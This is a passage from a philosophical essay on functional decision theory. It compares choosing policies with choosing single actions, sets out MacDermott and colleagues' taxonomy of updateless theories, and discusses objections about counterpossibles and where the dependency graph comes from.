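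The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of times an agent acts. *UDT1.01*, a post about making theories of this kind computable, counts the policies of an agent who acts repeatedly and receives a signal between actions. If she acts ten times, with two possible actions and two possible signals each time, her choices can depend on 1,023 different histories, so she has 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. A predictor could reward exactly one of them and punish all the others, so no shortcut for finding the best policy works for every problem.

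There may be no best policy if infinitely many observations are possible, which Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Suppose an agent can stop on any day, and stopping on day n pays 1 − 1/n dollars, while never stopping pays nothing. Every policy that stops is worse than one that stops a day later. Equation 4, by contrast, always has a solution because it compares a finite number of actions.

### Earlier versions of policy selection

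The reconstruction closely matches an earlier procedure from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). The agent has a graph of causal and logical connections, with one node for her algorithm. She sets that node to each policy in turn, follows the effects through the graph, and keeps the policy with the highest expected utility. According to a footnote, she then performs the action this policy assigns to her observation.

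Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only help. An agent who compares policies can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after conditioning on the observation, but an agent who conditions on her observations cannot always imitate the best policy. The comparison uses the agent's prior credences, so it will not persuade someone who thinks an agent should judge her options by what she now knows.

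The "retro blackmail" problem shows that a CDT agent would not become an FDT agent just by choosing policies. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code and uses it to predict whether the system would pay $100 million to stop a virus that would cost it $150 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the prediction is that the system would pay. A causal graph has no arrow from the system's present policy to the earlier copy of its code, so intervening on the policy doesn't change the prediction, and a CDT system pays. To refuse, it needs a graph in which the prediction depends on the output of its algorithm.

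Soares and Fallenstein credit policy selection to several people, including the philosophers David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham and the computer engineer Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Dai's original theory was updateless, meaning that an agent evaluates her options without conditioning on her current observation, but it chose a single output for the current input, as equation 4 does. In a later explanation quoted in *UDT1.01*, Dai said he had assumed that agents who chose each output well would end up with the best overall strategy, and then found an apparent counterexample.

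The revised theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011) formalizes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The algorithm calculates the expected utility of every mapping, selects the best one, f*, and returns f*(X) when it receives input X. If it stores f*, it never has to calculate expected utilities again. UDT 1.1 differs from the policy version of FDT mainly in how it evaluates a policy. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, UDT evaluates consequences by conditioning, as EDT does, while FDT intervenes on a graph.

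### Two numbered copies

Dai published the counterexample in 2010 in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that she is number 1 and the other that she is number 2. Each chooses A or B without communicating. Each receives $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Under equation 4, number 1 sets the node FDT(1) and number 2 sets FDT(2). Let r be the probability under P that FDT(2) is A. For number 1, choosing A is worth $10 × (1 − r) and choosing B is worth $10 × r. If r is 0.5, both options are worth $5, and the equation does not specify how to break the tie. If both copies break ties alphabetically, both choose A and win nothing. They also win nothing if each has a 60% chance of choosing A under P, because then both choose B.

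Connecting the two nodes with an arrow doesn't solve the problem. A comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* defends such a connection for twins in a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. If one twin's reasoning leads to cooperation, swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives the other twin's reasoning, so both cooperate. This helps when the twins need to do the same thing. But if swapping "1" and "2" turns one copy's reasoning into the other's, the copies always choose the same option, and both options are worth nothing.

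The policy version compares four policies:

| Number 1 | Number 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The two middle rows are still tied. But both copies compare the policies using the same P and G, and neither uses her number until she has chosen a policy. Any fixed rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first policy on the list, therefore gives them the same policy. Number 1 then chooses A and number 2 chooses B. If each broke the tie with her own coin toss, they would fail half the time.

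The action version can also succeed with the right beliefs. If, under P, the agent expects number 1 to choose A and number 2 to choose B, each copy does best by acting as expected. An agent that is certain and correct about both outputs must hold beliefs of this kind, because if it expected both copies to choose A, both would choose B. However, Equation 4 takes these beliefs as given and does not specify how the agent arrives at them.

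### Does the difference require several agents?

In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, correct beliefs do not help. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and asks whether she wants $10 or $20. They also simulate what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and give her nothing if the two answers differ.

Let r be the probability she assigns to asking for $20 if she saw the other side. Under equation 4, asking for $20 is worth $20 × r and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − r), so she asks for $10 if r is below 1/3. If she expects to ask for $10 on either side, she therefore does so, and her expectation is correct. Under the policy version, she compares all four combinations of requests and asks for $20 on both sides.

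*UDT1.01* explains the general problem by treating the agent's decisions in different situations as moves by different players who share one utility function. The action version improves one player's move while taking the others' moves as given. It can therefore reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves that no player can improve by changing only her own. The best policy is always an equilibrium, but there may be worse equilibria, and an agent using equation 4 may end up in one because of what she expects herself to do in other situations.

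The coin example has only one person in it, which seems to contradict the footnotes. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the simulation counts as a second agent. Soares and Fallenstein count agents this broadly when they describe all Newcomblike problems as multi-agent scenarios. But then "only in multi-agent dilemmas" excludes very little, because most problems that separate FDT from CDT involve a predictor or a copy.

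The gym example from the 2017 paper is harder to reconcile with the footnotes, because it has no predictor or simulation. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to the agent and skipping a visit is worth $1,000. Suppose that getting fit takes 36 weekly visits, each with its own function node. If no arrows connect these nodes and she expects to skip the other visits, she skips this one too under the action version, since one visit won't make her fit. Under the policy version, she compares whole schedules. Going every week is worth $1,000,000 and skipping every week is worth $36,000, so she goes. The difference between the versions matters here even though she is the only agent, unless her later selves count as other agents.

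In the same paper's voting example, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents will vote because their decisions depend on one another. If each voter's input includes her own name, however, there are ten function nodes, and without arrows between them, a voter following equation 4 pays only if she thinks there is at least a 0.1% chance that the other nine will all vote. Under the policy version, if all ten have the same P and G, they choose the policy on which everyone votes, and each gains $999,000. The claim that the choice of version makes no difference to the paper therefore depends on including these arrows or treating the voters' inputs as identical.

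### An objection from asymmetric games

The blog post *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that an agent who knew in advance what it would face would not choose to follow equation 4. This conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that, as far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an FDT agent facing such problems would not want to switch to another theory.

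In the post's example, someone clones an agent and makes the clones play a prisoner's dilemma. One clone, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns her own role, and the guard's payoffs are slightly better:

| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

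The guard intervenes on FDT(guard) and the inmate on FDT(inmate). A function can return different outputs for different inputs, so neither node is downstream of the other. The post concludes that each clone treats the other's action as fixed, so both defect. They would have done better by committing in advance to cooperate in either role.

Adding a shared computation that feeds into both nodes would not change this. When the guard intervenes on FDT(guard), she cuts the arrow from the shared computation, so her intervention cannot affect the inmate. To affect him, she would have to intervene on the shared computation. A commenter, Menotim, pointed out that the policy version in footnote 7 does this. The post's author accepted that it seems to work and added a note limiting the objection to the version in the paper's equations.

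However, equation 4 does not recommend defection in this example if P gives the agent an even chance of each role. Let s be her probability that FDT(inmate) is "cooperate". If the guard cooperates instead of defecting, the guard loses 4 − 2s and the inmate gains 6 + 2s. On the agent's prior credences, she is equally likely to be either of them. Setting FDT(guard) to "cooperate" therefore changes her expected utility by

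½(6 + 2s) − ½(4 − 2s) = 1 + 2s

This is positive for every s, so she cooperates. The same calculation applies to the inmate. The post assumes that FDT does not condition on the observation, but its argument for defection includes only the payoffs of the role the agent has been given.

More generally, if p is her prior probability of being the guard, cooperating as the guard is better when 6 + 2s is greater than 10p. She defects if P already makes her certain that she is the guard. In that case, choosing policies instead of actions would not help the clones. The guard would choose the policy "the guard defects and the inmate cooperates", which is worth 6 to her. The inmate, also certain of her role, would choose the opposite policy, so both would defect.

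The numbered copies are a better example for the objection. Before she is copied, an agent who can't predict her own outputs would want to commit to "number 1 chooses A and number 2 chooses B", and equation 4 may not lead her to do this. The reply that appeals to policies works in that case.

### Decision rules as nodes

MacDermott and colleagues define FDT with a node for the agent's whole decision rule. They use mechanised causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable an extra parent called its mechanism. The mechanism's value determines how the variable depends on its other parents. A decision variable's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. If the problem has only one decision, this rule is the same as her policy.

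In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision and the prediction both have arrows into the utility. The decision rule has one arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism of the prediction. These two arrows explain why the prediction matches the decision, so the graph needs no separate "predisposition". In the transparent version, an extra arrow runs from the prediction to the decision.

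With RULE for the decision rule, they define FDT as choosing the rule that maximises

E(U | do(RULE = π))

in a graph that includes logical effects. This is the reconstructed policy version in different notation. MacDermott and colleagues note that the 2017 equation selects only the action for the current observation, and say that they treat it as selecting the whole rule for simplicity. Their definition therefore solves the problem of the numbered copies, which equation 4 does not.

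They classify decision theories in two ways. A theory can evaluate an option by conditioning, by intervening in an ordinary causal graph, or by intervening in a graph with logical effects. It can also be "updateful", choosing an act after conditioning on the observation, or updateless, choosing a rule without conditioning. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
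|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U given ACT, OBS) | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | E(U given do(ACT), OBS), causal graph | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U given do(ACT), OBS), logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U given RULE) | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U given do(RULE)), causal graph | One box | One box | Defect |
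| FDT | E(U given do(RULE)), logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem because the predictor bases the prediction on the agent's physical decision rule. An ordinary causal graph already includes an arrow from that rule to the prediction. Updateless CDT and FDT disagree on only one of the three problems in the table, the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the twin's rule does not physically depend on the agent's.

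Updateless EDT gives the same answers as FDT in all three. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. It also requires less information, since the agent needs to know only how her rule correlates with other things.

The classification simplifies one by Scott Garrabrant, which separately distinguishes controlling a physical act from controlling an algorithm and allows eight combinations. MacDermott and colleagues merge some of them because the extra distinction makes no difference to an evidential agent. For her, evidence about what she decides is also evidence about what similar agents decide, and vice versa.

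### Choosing a policy after conditioning

MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updateless" to "policy selection", because choosing a policy doesn't help an agent in the transparent Newcomb problem if she still conditions on her observation. Once she conditions on seeing a full box, what she would do on seeing an empty one no longer matters, and every policy of taking both boxes when the box is full is worth $1,000 more than every policy of taking one. She therefore takes both, as she would if she were choosing a single act.

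They add that it is "somewhat difficult" to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy differs from choosing an act once the agent conditions. The problem with the numbered copies is an example. If number 1 conditions on being number 1 and compares policies, the policy "number 1 chooses A and number 2 chooses B" is still worth $10 to her. Number 2 calculates the same values, so if both copies break ties by the same rule, they choose the same policy and win. If they compare single acts, they face the original tie.

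Choosing policies and not conditioning therefore solve different problems. The table gives the results of each combination in a logical graph, assuming that the agents initially treat the two numbers alike and think each role equally likely:

| What the agent compares | Conditions on the observation? | Numbered copies | Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Guard and inmate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | No | May fail | One box | Cooperate |
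| Single outputs | Yes | May fail | Two boxes | Defect |
| Policies | No | Win $10 | One box | Cooperate |
| Policies | Yes | Win $10 | Two boxes | Defect |

The first row is equation 4, and the third is the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. The guard and inmate defect only in the rows where they condition, so the result in the asymmetric-games objection comes from conditioning rather than from choosing single outputs.

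The two versions are the same if the agents have nothing to observe, because a policy then consists of a single action. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about normal-form games, where each player makes one choice without observing anything first. Being updateless cannot change what an agent does against her twin in such a game.

### Updateful FDT and XOR blackmail

MacDermott and colleagues also say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" on XOR blackmail, but their formula does not support this. They suggest building the graph for updateful FDT by reversing the arrow between the rule and the act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule. The prediction then changes with the agent's act, and she conditions on the letter afterwards. This amounts to rule B (intervene, then condition), under which an agent pays, as an EDT agent does.

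The reversed arrow also creates a loop, which these graphs do not allow. The act affects the rule, the rule affects the prediction, the prediction affects whether the letter arrives, and the letter affects the act. Intervening on the act breaks the loop, but the graph is invalid before the intervention.

A different rule would give the verdict they expect. The agent could condition on the letter first, then set her act and recompute everything downstream of it while holding the letter fixed. Her probability of termites would be the same for both acts, so she would refuse to pay. In the transparent Newcomb problem, she would hold the full box fixed and take both boxes, which matches their table. But the formula E(U | do(ACT), OBS) conditions on the observation only after the intervention has changed how likely that observation is, so it does not describe this rule.

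## Supposing that a function has a different output

The output of a mathematical function on a given input could not have been different. If an FDT agent has two options, one of her hypotheticals is therefore impossible, and if she has ten options, nine of her hypotheticals are. She normally can't tell which hypotheticals are impossible until she has finished choosing. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible, and FDT relies on counterpossibles in every choice it evaluates.

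### The objection

Critics regard this as a gap in the definition. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent's function f returns its output of necessity, so "f outputs a" is impossible for every option a except one.
2. To value an option, the agent needs the probability of each outcome on the supposition that f outputs that option.
3. Nobody has a satisfactory account of probabilities under impossible suppositions.
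4. FDT therefore gives no definite value to most options, and its definition is incomplete.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept premise 1 and concede premise 3, which they call the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT needs a more developed theory of counterpossibles to succeed, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein treat such a theory as necessary for generally intelligent agents that are part of the environment they reason about.

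The objection still applies to Equation 4 even though it takes the graph G as given, because an arrow from the function node to the prediction already represents the counterpossible judgement that the prediction would be different if f returned something else.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek challenges premises 2 and 3, despite being a causal decision theorist who disagrees with FDT's verdicts.

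### Why the standard semantics is no use

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of counterfactuals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds that are most like ours among those where A is true. If A is true in no possible world, the conditional is trivially true, because no world can falsify it. So "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the calculator would display 7337" is true, but so is "if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the calculator would display a horse".

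An agent who used this account could not rank her options properly. Levinstein and Soares's first formula weights each state by the probability of the conditional "if my algorithm were to output a, the state would be s". Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has a function that returns "one box", and she gives every trivially true conditional probability 1. She is then certain that if the function returned "two boxes", box B would be full, and also certain that it would be empty. The formula values two-boxing at $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000 and one-boxing at $990,000, so by the formula she should take both boxes.

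Now suppose the function returns "two boxes". One-boxing is then impossible and is worth $1,000,000 + $0 = $1,000,000, while two-boxing is worth $11,000. Whatever the function returns, the formula ranks the other option higher, so no function could comply with it. This is why the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* specifies that FDT needs "non-trivial" logical counterfactuals.

Replacing counterfactuals with logical implication leads to similar trouble, because a false statement implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein describe an idealised procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy for which it finds a proof that the policy leads to the outcome. They apply it to a program that always selects "Low", in a setting where "High", "Med" and "Low" lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never selects "Med",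 there is a proof that selecting "Med" would lead to the outcome worth 3. The procedure may therefore identify "Med" as the best policy.

The procedure works when it evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it would not select some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. It would then select the policy, contradicting the first proof. So if the axioms are consistent, it can't prove that it won't select a given policy. This argument doesn't apply when the procedure evaluates what some other program should have done.

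Schwarz thinks that mathematical practice supports the trivial reading. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime and derives consequences until one is absurd. Mathematicians seem willing to accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so on this reading, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be both empty and full. A defender of FDT could adopt a paraconsistent logic, in which contradictions do not imply everything, but would then have to justify which inferences remain valid.

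### Schwarz's worry about probability

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's credences can remain probabilities once she supposes something impossible. Let H be the false statement "f outputs two boxes", and let Q be her credences when she supposes that H is true.

1. Q(H) = 1, because she is supposing H.
2. Q(axioms) = 1, where the axioms are the elementary facts of arithmetic that determine what f returns. Schwarz thinks she must keep these, since all bets are off if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1.
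3. The axioms logically imply not-H.
4. Anything implied by a statement with probability 1 must also have probability 1, so Q(not-H) = 1.
5. The probability of not-H must be 1 minus the probability of H, so Q(not-H) = 0.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so Q breaks the rules of probability. An expected utility calculated from Q would have no clear meaning.

In the small models of the 2017 paper, the derivation stops at line 2, because they have no variable for the axioms of arithmetic.

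The same difficulty arises when a model contains several mathematical facts. Suppose an agent's model has one node for 6288 + 1048 and another for 1048 + 6288, and she sets the first to 7337. If the second stays at 7336, she is imagining a kind of addition in which the order of the numbers matters. If she draws an arrow from the first to the second so that both change, she must decide what happens to 6288 + 1049. Each of these models can give her coherent probabilities, so the rules of probability don't determine which she should use.

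Kocurek gives a more general answer by distinguishing the language in which a theorist states the rules of probability from the language in which the agent thinks. An intuitionist, for example, is a logician who does not accept every instance of "A or not A". The theorist can say both that her credences obey the classical rules and that she is less than certain of what she would express as "A or not A", because "not" has different meanings in the two languages. Similarly, an agent can suppose a sentence of the form "A and not A" and give it probability 1, while what the theorist means by a contradiction still has probability 0.

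Kocurek's proposal blocks line 3 of Schwarz's derivation. The axioms imply not-H only if the words all keep their usual meanings, but under this proposal the agent supposes H by considering interpretations that make it true. To evaluate a counterpossible, she looks at combinations of an interpretation and a possible world that make the "if" clause true, and checks whether the "then" clause is also true there.

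This shows that an agent can suppose the impossible without being incoherent. But it doesn't determine her probabilities, because a sentence can be reinterpreted in many ways and only some are reasonable. Kocurek says that what counts as reasonable depends on context, and that in a sense the problem of counterpossibles remains.

There are many theories of counterpossibles, so premise 3 is true only in a limited sense. Kocurek sorts these theories into three families. The first adds impossible worlds to the standard semantics and ranks them by similarity to ours. The second adds nodes for necessary facts to causal models, as equation 4 does. The third, Kocurek's own approach, reinterprets the words in the counterpossible. Logicians are still developing new systems, such as the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

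FDT has no agreed way to get the particular judgements it needs from any of these theories. A theory based on similarity between worlds, for instance, may give the wrong ones. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws of nature, because those laws rely on mathematics. But an agent working out what a predictor would have done needs a world in which nearly everything else stays the same.

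### Replies from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty of supposing that a function has a different output as "technical rather than philosophical". The twin prime conjecture was open when they wrote, and they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if it were false. Either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction, so people can evidently reason about impossible statements.

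The example shows that people can have sensible credences about mathematical questions they have not settled, and an FDT agent starts deliberating in this position. But a mathematician who asks what else is true if the conjecture is false treats its falsehood as something he might discover, whereas the FDT agent wants to know what would be different if her function returned something else. Answering the mathematician's question would give the agent conditional credences, which EDT uses, rather than the effects of an intervention.

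The agent may also stop being uncertain about the function's output before she has finished evaluating the hypothetical. An FDT agent who understands Newcomb's problem is almost certain that she will one-box, yet she still has to evaluate two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example for this case, which is that elliptic curves would have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, so this is a real counterpossible. However, they established the connection with elliptic curves in order to prove the theorem by contradiction, whereas the FDT agent has to use her supposition without following it to the contradiction.

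Soares and Fallenstein were less confident that the problem is merely technical. They asked which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output, and how this would affect other logical statements. They said it was not clear that these questions are even meaningful.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an FDT agent does not need a complete theory of counterpossibles. The agent only has to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if the FDT algorithm had a different output. People have some ability to notice when others are predicting them and take this into account, so workable heuristics must exist.

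This is a good reply when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's function. Levinstein and Soares say that any acceptable theory will make all copies of a function change together. But most predictors use something simpler than a copy. The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* considers a predictor whose algorithm differs from the agent's but reliably gives the same output. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to decide whether the predictor's algorithm would also have returned "two boxes" if hers had. The post argues that there is no fact about how one mathematical function would differ if another did, and that FDT therefore gives no recommendation in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

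The appeal to human heuristics has another weakness. When people consider how a friend would have predicted them if they themselves had been less reliable, they imagine a different person, who could have existed. Their skill at such judgements doesn't show that they can reason about a fixed function with a different output.

The remaining reply is that CDT has an analogous problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can take only one action, but a CDT agent still imagines taking the others. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to "controlling" the output of a function is also an objection to a deterministic CDT agent "controlling" her act. They also compare a CDT agent, who imagines changing her act while her function's output stays the same, to someone who imagines a working calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048.

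This argument successfully defends choosing by means of hypotheticals that will not come true, but it doesn't show that FDT and CDT need equally problematic hypotheticals. Given the past and the laws of nature, a deterministic agent could not have taken the other box, but there is no contradiction in her taking it. She takes it in some possible worlds with a slightly different past or slightly different laws, so the standard semantics can evaluate a CDT agent's conditionals. Schwarz adds that a CDT agent who considers one-boxing can imagine that her decision function outputs "one box", so she doesn't have to imagine her body disobeying it.

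The comparison is closer if a CDT agent knows that her program returns "two boxes" and that her hardware never fails. If she then supposes that she takes one box, she can avoid a contradiction by giving up one of these beliefs, for example by imagining a hardware fault. An FDT agent cannot do this, because she supposes that the program itself returns a different output.

### Asking "what if I used another function?"

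Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that is meant to avoid counterpossibles. An FDT′ agent has a set of functions f₁, f₂ and so on. For each, she asks how much utility she would get if she used it to make her decisions, and she then takes the action that the best one outputs. Her actual function, d, carries out this comparison and is not in the set.

They reject FDT′ because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor predicts the output of d. If the agent merely imagines using f₁ instead, the prediction about d stays the same and no longer matches her act. To restore the match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f₁. She must then work out what they would predict if d returned something it does not return, which is again a counterpossible.

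The argument assumes that the predictor would still be predicting d, which need not be true if the predictor made the prediction by studying the agent. If she had been using f₁ at the time, the predictor would have predicted the output of f₁. The prediction would match her act, and d would return what it returns now. Schwarz makes a similar proposal, that the agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is possible, because there are possible agents who choose A. Schwarz can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood instead.

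### Conditioning on the output

Footnote 9 of the 2017 paper gives a formula for the evidential version of FDT, which conditions on the function's output:

FDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | FDT(M̲, x̲) = a)

M is the agent's world-model. This version would not need a graph, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not adopt it because nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it requires. Soares and Fallenstein add that conditioning could bring back EDT's difficulties with options the agent is certain she won't choose, including the mistaken inference in the cosmic ray problem.

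An agent who has not yet worked out her function's output is naturally uncertain about it, so her conditional probabilities could be well defined. The objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* applies even then. Suppose a gene is common among people who two-box, and a predictor fills box B by checking only for the gene. If the agent learned that her algorithm one-boxes, she would think it less likely that she has the gene and more likely that the box is full. The evidential version therefore recommends one-boxing, although neither the gene nor the prediction depends on what her function returns. According to the post, this version is just updateless EDT.

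The function node has no parents, so conditioning on it is equivalent to intervening on it, as shown earlier, provided that P does not already include evidence that depends on the node. Here the agent knows how common the gene is among two-boxers, and this statistic depends partly on her function if some of the people counted use it too. Those people belong to the group that mostly has the gene if the function returns "two boxes", and to the group that mostly lacks it if the function returns "one box". The output is therefore evidence about her own genes, although her genes cannot affect it. Intervening on the node, by contrast, leaves her probability of having the gene unchanged.

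### Two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm"

Kocurek's main argument concerns premise 2. The phrase "if the agent's decision algorithm were to output a" is ambiguous in the same way as a remark about a raffle. Suppose ticket 4713 won, and someone says, "If the winning number had been even, I would have won." The speaker means that a different ticket might have won, which is possible. But the sentence can also be read as being about the number 4713, and then it supposes that an odd number is even.

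On the fixed reading, "the agent's decision algorithm" refers to f, the function she actually uses, even when we describe other possible worlds, so supposing that it has a different output is supposing something impossible. On the world-relative reading, the phrase refers in each world to whatever algorithm she uses there, so we suppose only that she uses an algorithm that outputs a. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. Equation 4 uses the fixed reading, because it names the function and all its inputs.

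Kocurek thinks that the world-relative reading suits most human decisions. People don't know which function describes their own decision-making, and what would happen if f had a different output matters only to someone who is certain that she uses f.

The two readings coincide under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. With "‖" meaning "on the supposition that", it requires two things for every option a:

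P(my algorithm is f ‖ my algorithm outputs a) = 1

P(my algorithm is f ‖ f outputs a) = 1

The agent is sure that she would still be using f whatever it returned. So if she supposes that her algorithm outputs a, she is certain that f outputs a, and vice versa. Given some modest further assumptions about supposition, the two suppositions therefore lead to the same probabilities for everything else.

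Kocurek suggests that a person might meet this requirement after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. But the requirement is more natural for artificial agents with access to their own source code, and Kocurek notes that FDT's developers originally had such agents in mind.

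But access to source code may not be enough. A program that has read its code can be certain that it runs f and still believe that if it had taken both boxes, it would have been because someone had programmed it differently. Counterfactual Robustness rules this out because it concerns what the agent holds fixed when she supposes something, not just what she believes. Schwarz raises the same point about the 2017 paper, which holds fixed the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT under every supposition without explaining why.

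The assumption also has the odd consequence that the agent considers an impossible way for a statement to be true even when there are possible ones. "My algorithm outputs two boxes" could be true, since the agent might have used a different algorithm. Under Counterfactual Robustness, however, she evaluates it by imagining that f, which returns "one box", returns "two boxes". As Kocurek notes, this violates a principle from Daniel Nolan's work on impossible worlds that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

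### Does the world-relative reading keep FDT's verdicts?

Kocurek says that it arguably does, and gives three examples: one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and staying in Damascus when Death has predicted where the agent will be. The first depends on when the supposed difference begins. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent's brain last week. If the agent's algorithm had already been one that two-boxes, the scan would have shown this and box B would be empty. If it had become one only this morning, the box would still be full. The agent therefore has to imagine that her algorithm was already different before the scan. In the smoking lesion problem, she has had the lesion since birth and her algorithm does not cause it, so she smokes.

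The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder. Suppose someone made the twins by copying one person. If the agent had used a different algorithm after the copying, her twin would still have used the old one, so she should defect. Both algorithms change only if she imagines a difference in the original person. Yudkowsky and Soares also want FDT to cover agents with no shared history. They imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently, and two species that independently develop the same decision theory. If one agent had used a different algorithm, the other would not have been affected. On the fixed reading, the two agents use the same function, so a different output for one is a different output for both, and they cooperate.

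With ordinary causal suppositions, the world-relative reading amounts to what MacDermott and colleagues call updateless CDT. This theory one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin. Counterpossibles are therefore unnecessary when a predictor has examined the agent, but they are needed when another agent merely computes the same function.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, the world-relative reading gives the more attractive answer. An agent is deciding whether to have children, which would make her life miserable, though she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably never have been born, so Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having them. Suppose a good life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 50 and not existing 0.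 Let q be the probability that her father's choice depended on the same output as hers, and suppose that he would have had her if it did not. Not having children is worth 100 × (1 − q) and having them is worth 50, so she should have them if q is above one half.

A defender of FDT could reply that her father's observations were different, so he used a different function node. The recommendation then requires an arrow between the two nodes. The world-relative reading gives a simpler answer, which is that her father would still have had her if she had been the kind of person who doesn't have children, so she is free to choose the better life.

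| Problem | Fixed reading | World-relative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor scanned the agent | One box | One box, if she imagines a difference that began before the scan |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Smoke |
| Twin copied from the same person | Cooperate | Defect, unless she imagines a difference that began before the copying |
| Twin with no shared history | Cooperate | Defect |
| Procreation, q above one half | Have children | Don't have children |

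On the world-relative reading, the node the agent intervenes on may have parents, because a lesion can affect which function a person uses. Levinstein and Soares could then no longer reject on principle the Murder Lesion graph in which FDT gives the same answer as CDT.

To avoid counterpossibles and still cooperate with a distant twin, a functional decision theorist could instead suppose that "the algorithm my twin and I share" outputs "defect". This supposition is possible, because the twins might have shared a different algorithm. But it holds the sharing fixed while the algorithm varies, and ordinary causation gives no reason to do so when the twins have never interacted. The theorist would need to know which similarities between herself and others to hold fixed, and the dependency graph is supposed to contain that information.

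## Where the dependency graph comes from

Equation 4 takes the dependency graph as an input, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how an agent would obtain one. They also leave open when the output of a near-copy of the agent's decision function should vary with the output of the original, how the agent forms consistent credences, and how an agent with limited computing power would evaluate the equation. EDT and CDT have some of the same gaps.

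| What is missing | How Yudkowsky and Soares describe it | Does EDT have this gap? | Does CDT have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to infer the dependency graph | "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory" | No, it uses no graph | Partly: it needs a causal graph, but experiments can reveal causes |
| When a near-copy counts | They set aside "exactly how she achieves this feat of imagination" | No, it needs only correlations | No, it needs only causes |
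| How to form consistent initial credences | "nontrivial if the agent has beliefs about her own actions" | Yes | Yes |
| How a bounded agent computes the answer | "intractable" for a realistic model | Yes | Yes |

### Why experiments reveal causes but not logical dependence

Researchers have good methods for finding causal arrows, and the most direct is a randomised experiment. For example, among people with Cheryl's risk of potassium deficiency, those who choose to eat a banana get far more migraines than the rest, because the deficiency causes both. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who eats one, migraines will be equally common in both groups. The coin replaces the deficiency as the cause of eating the banana, so the experiment physically carries out the do operation. If bananas did cause migraines, the groups would differ.

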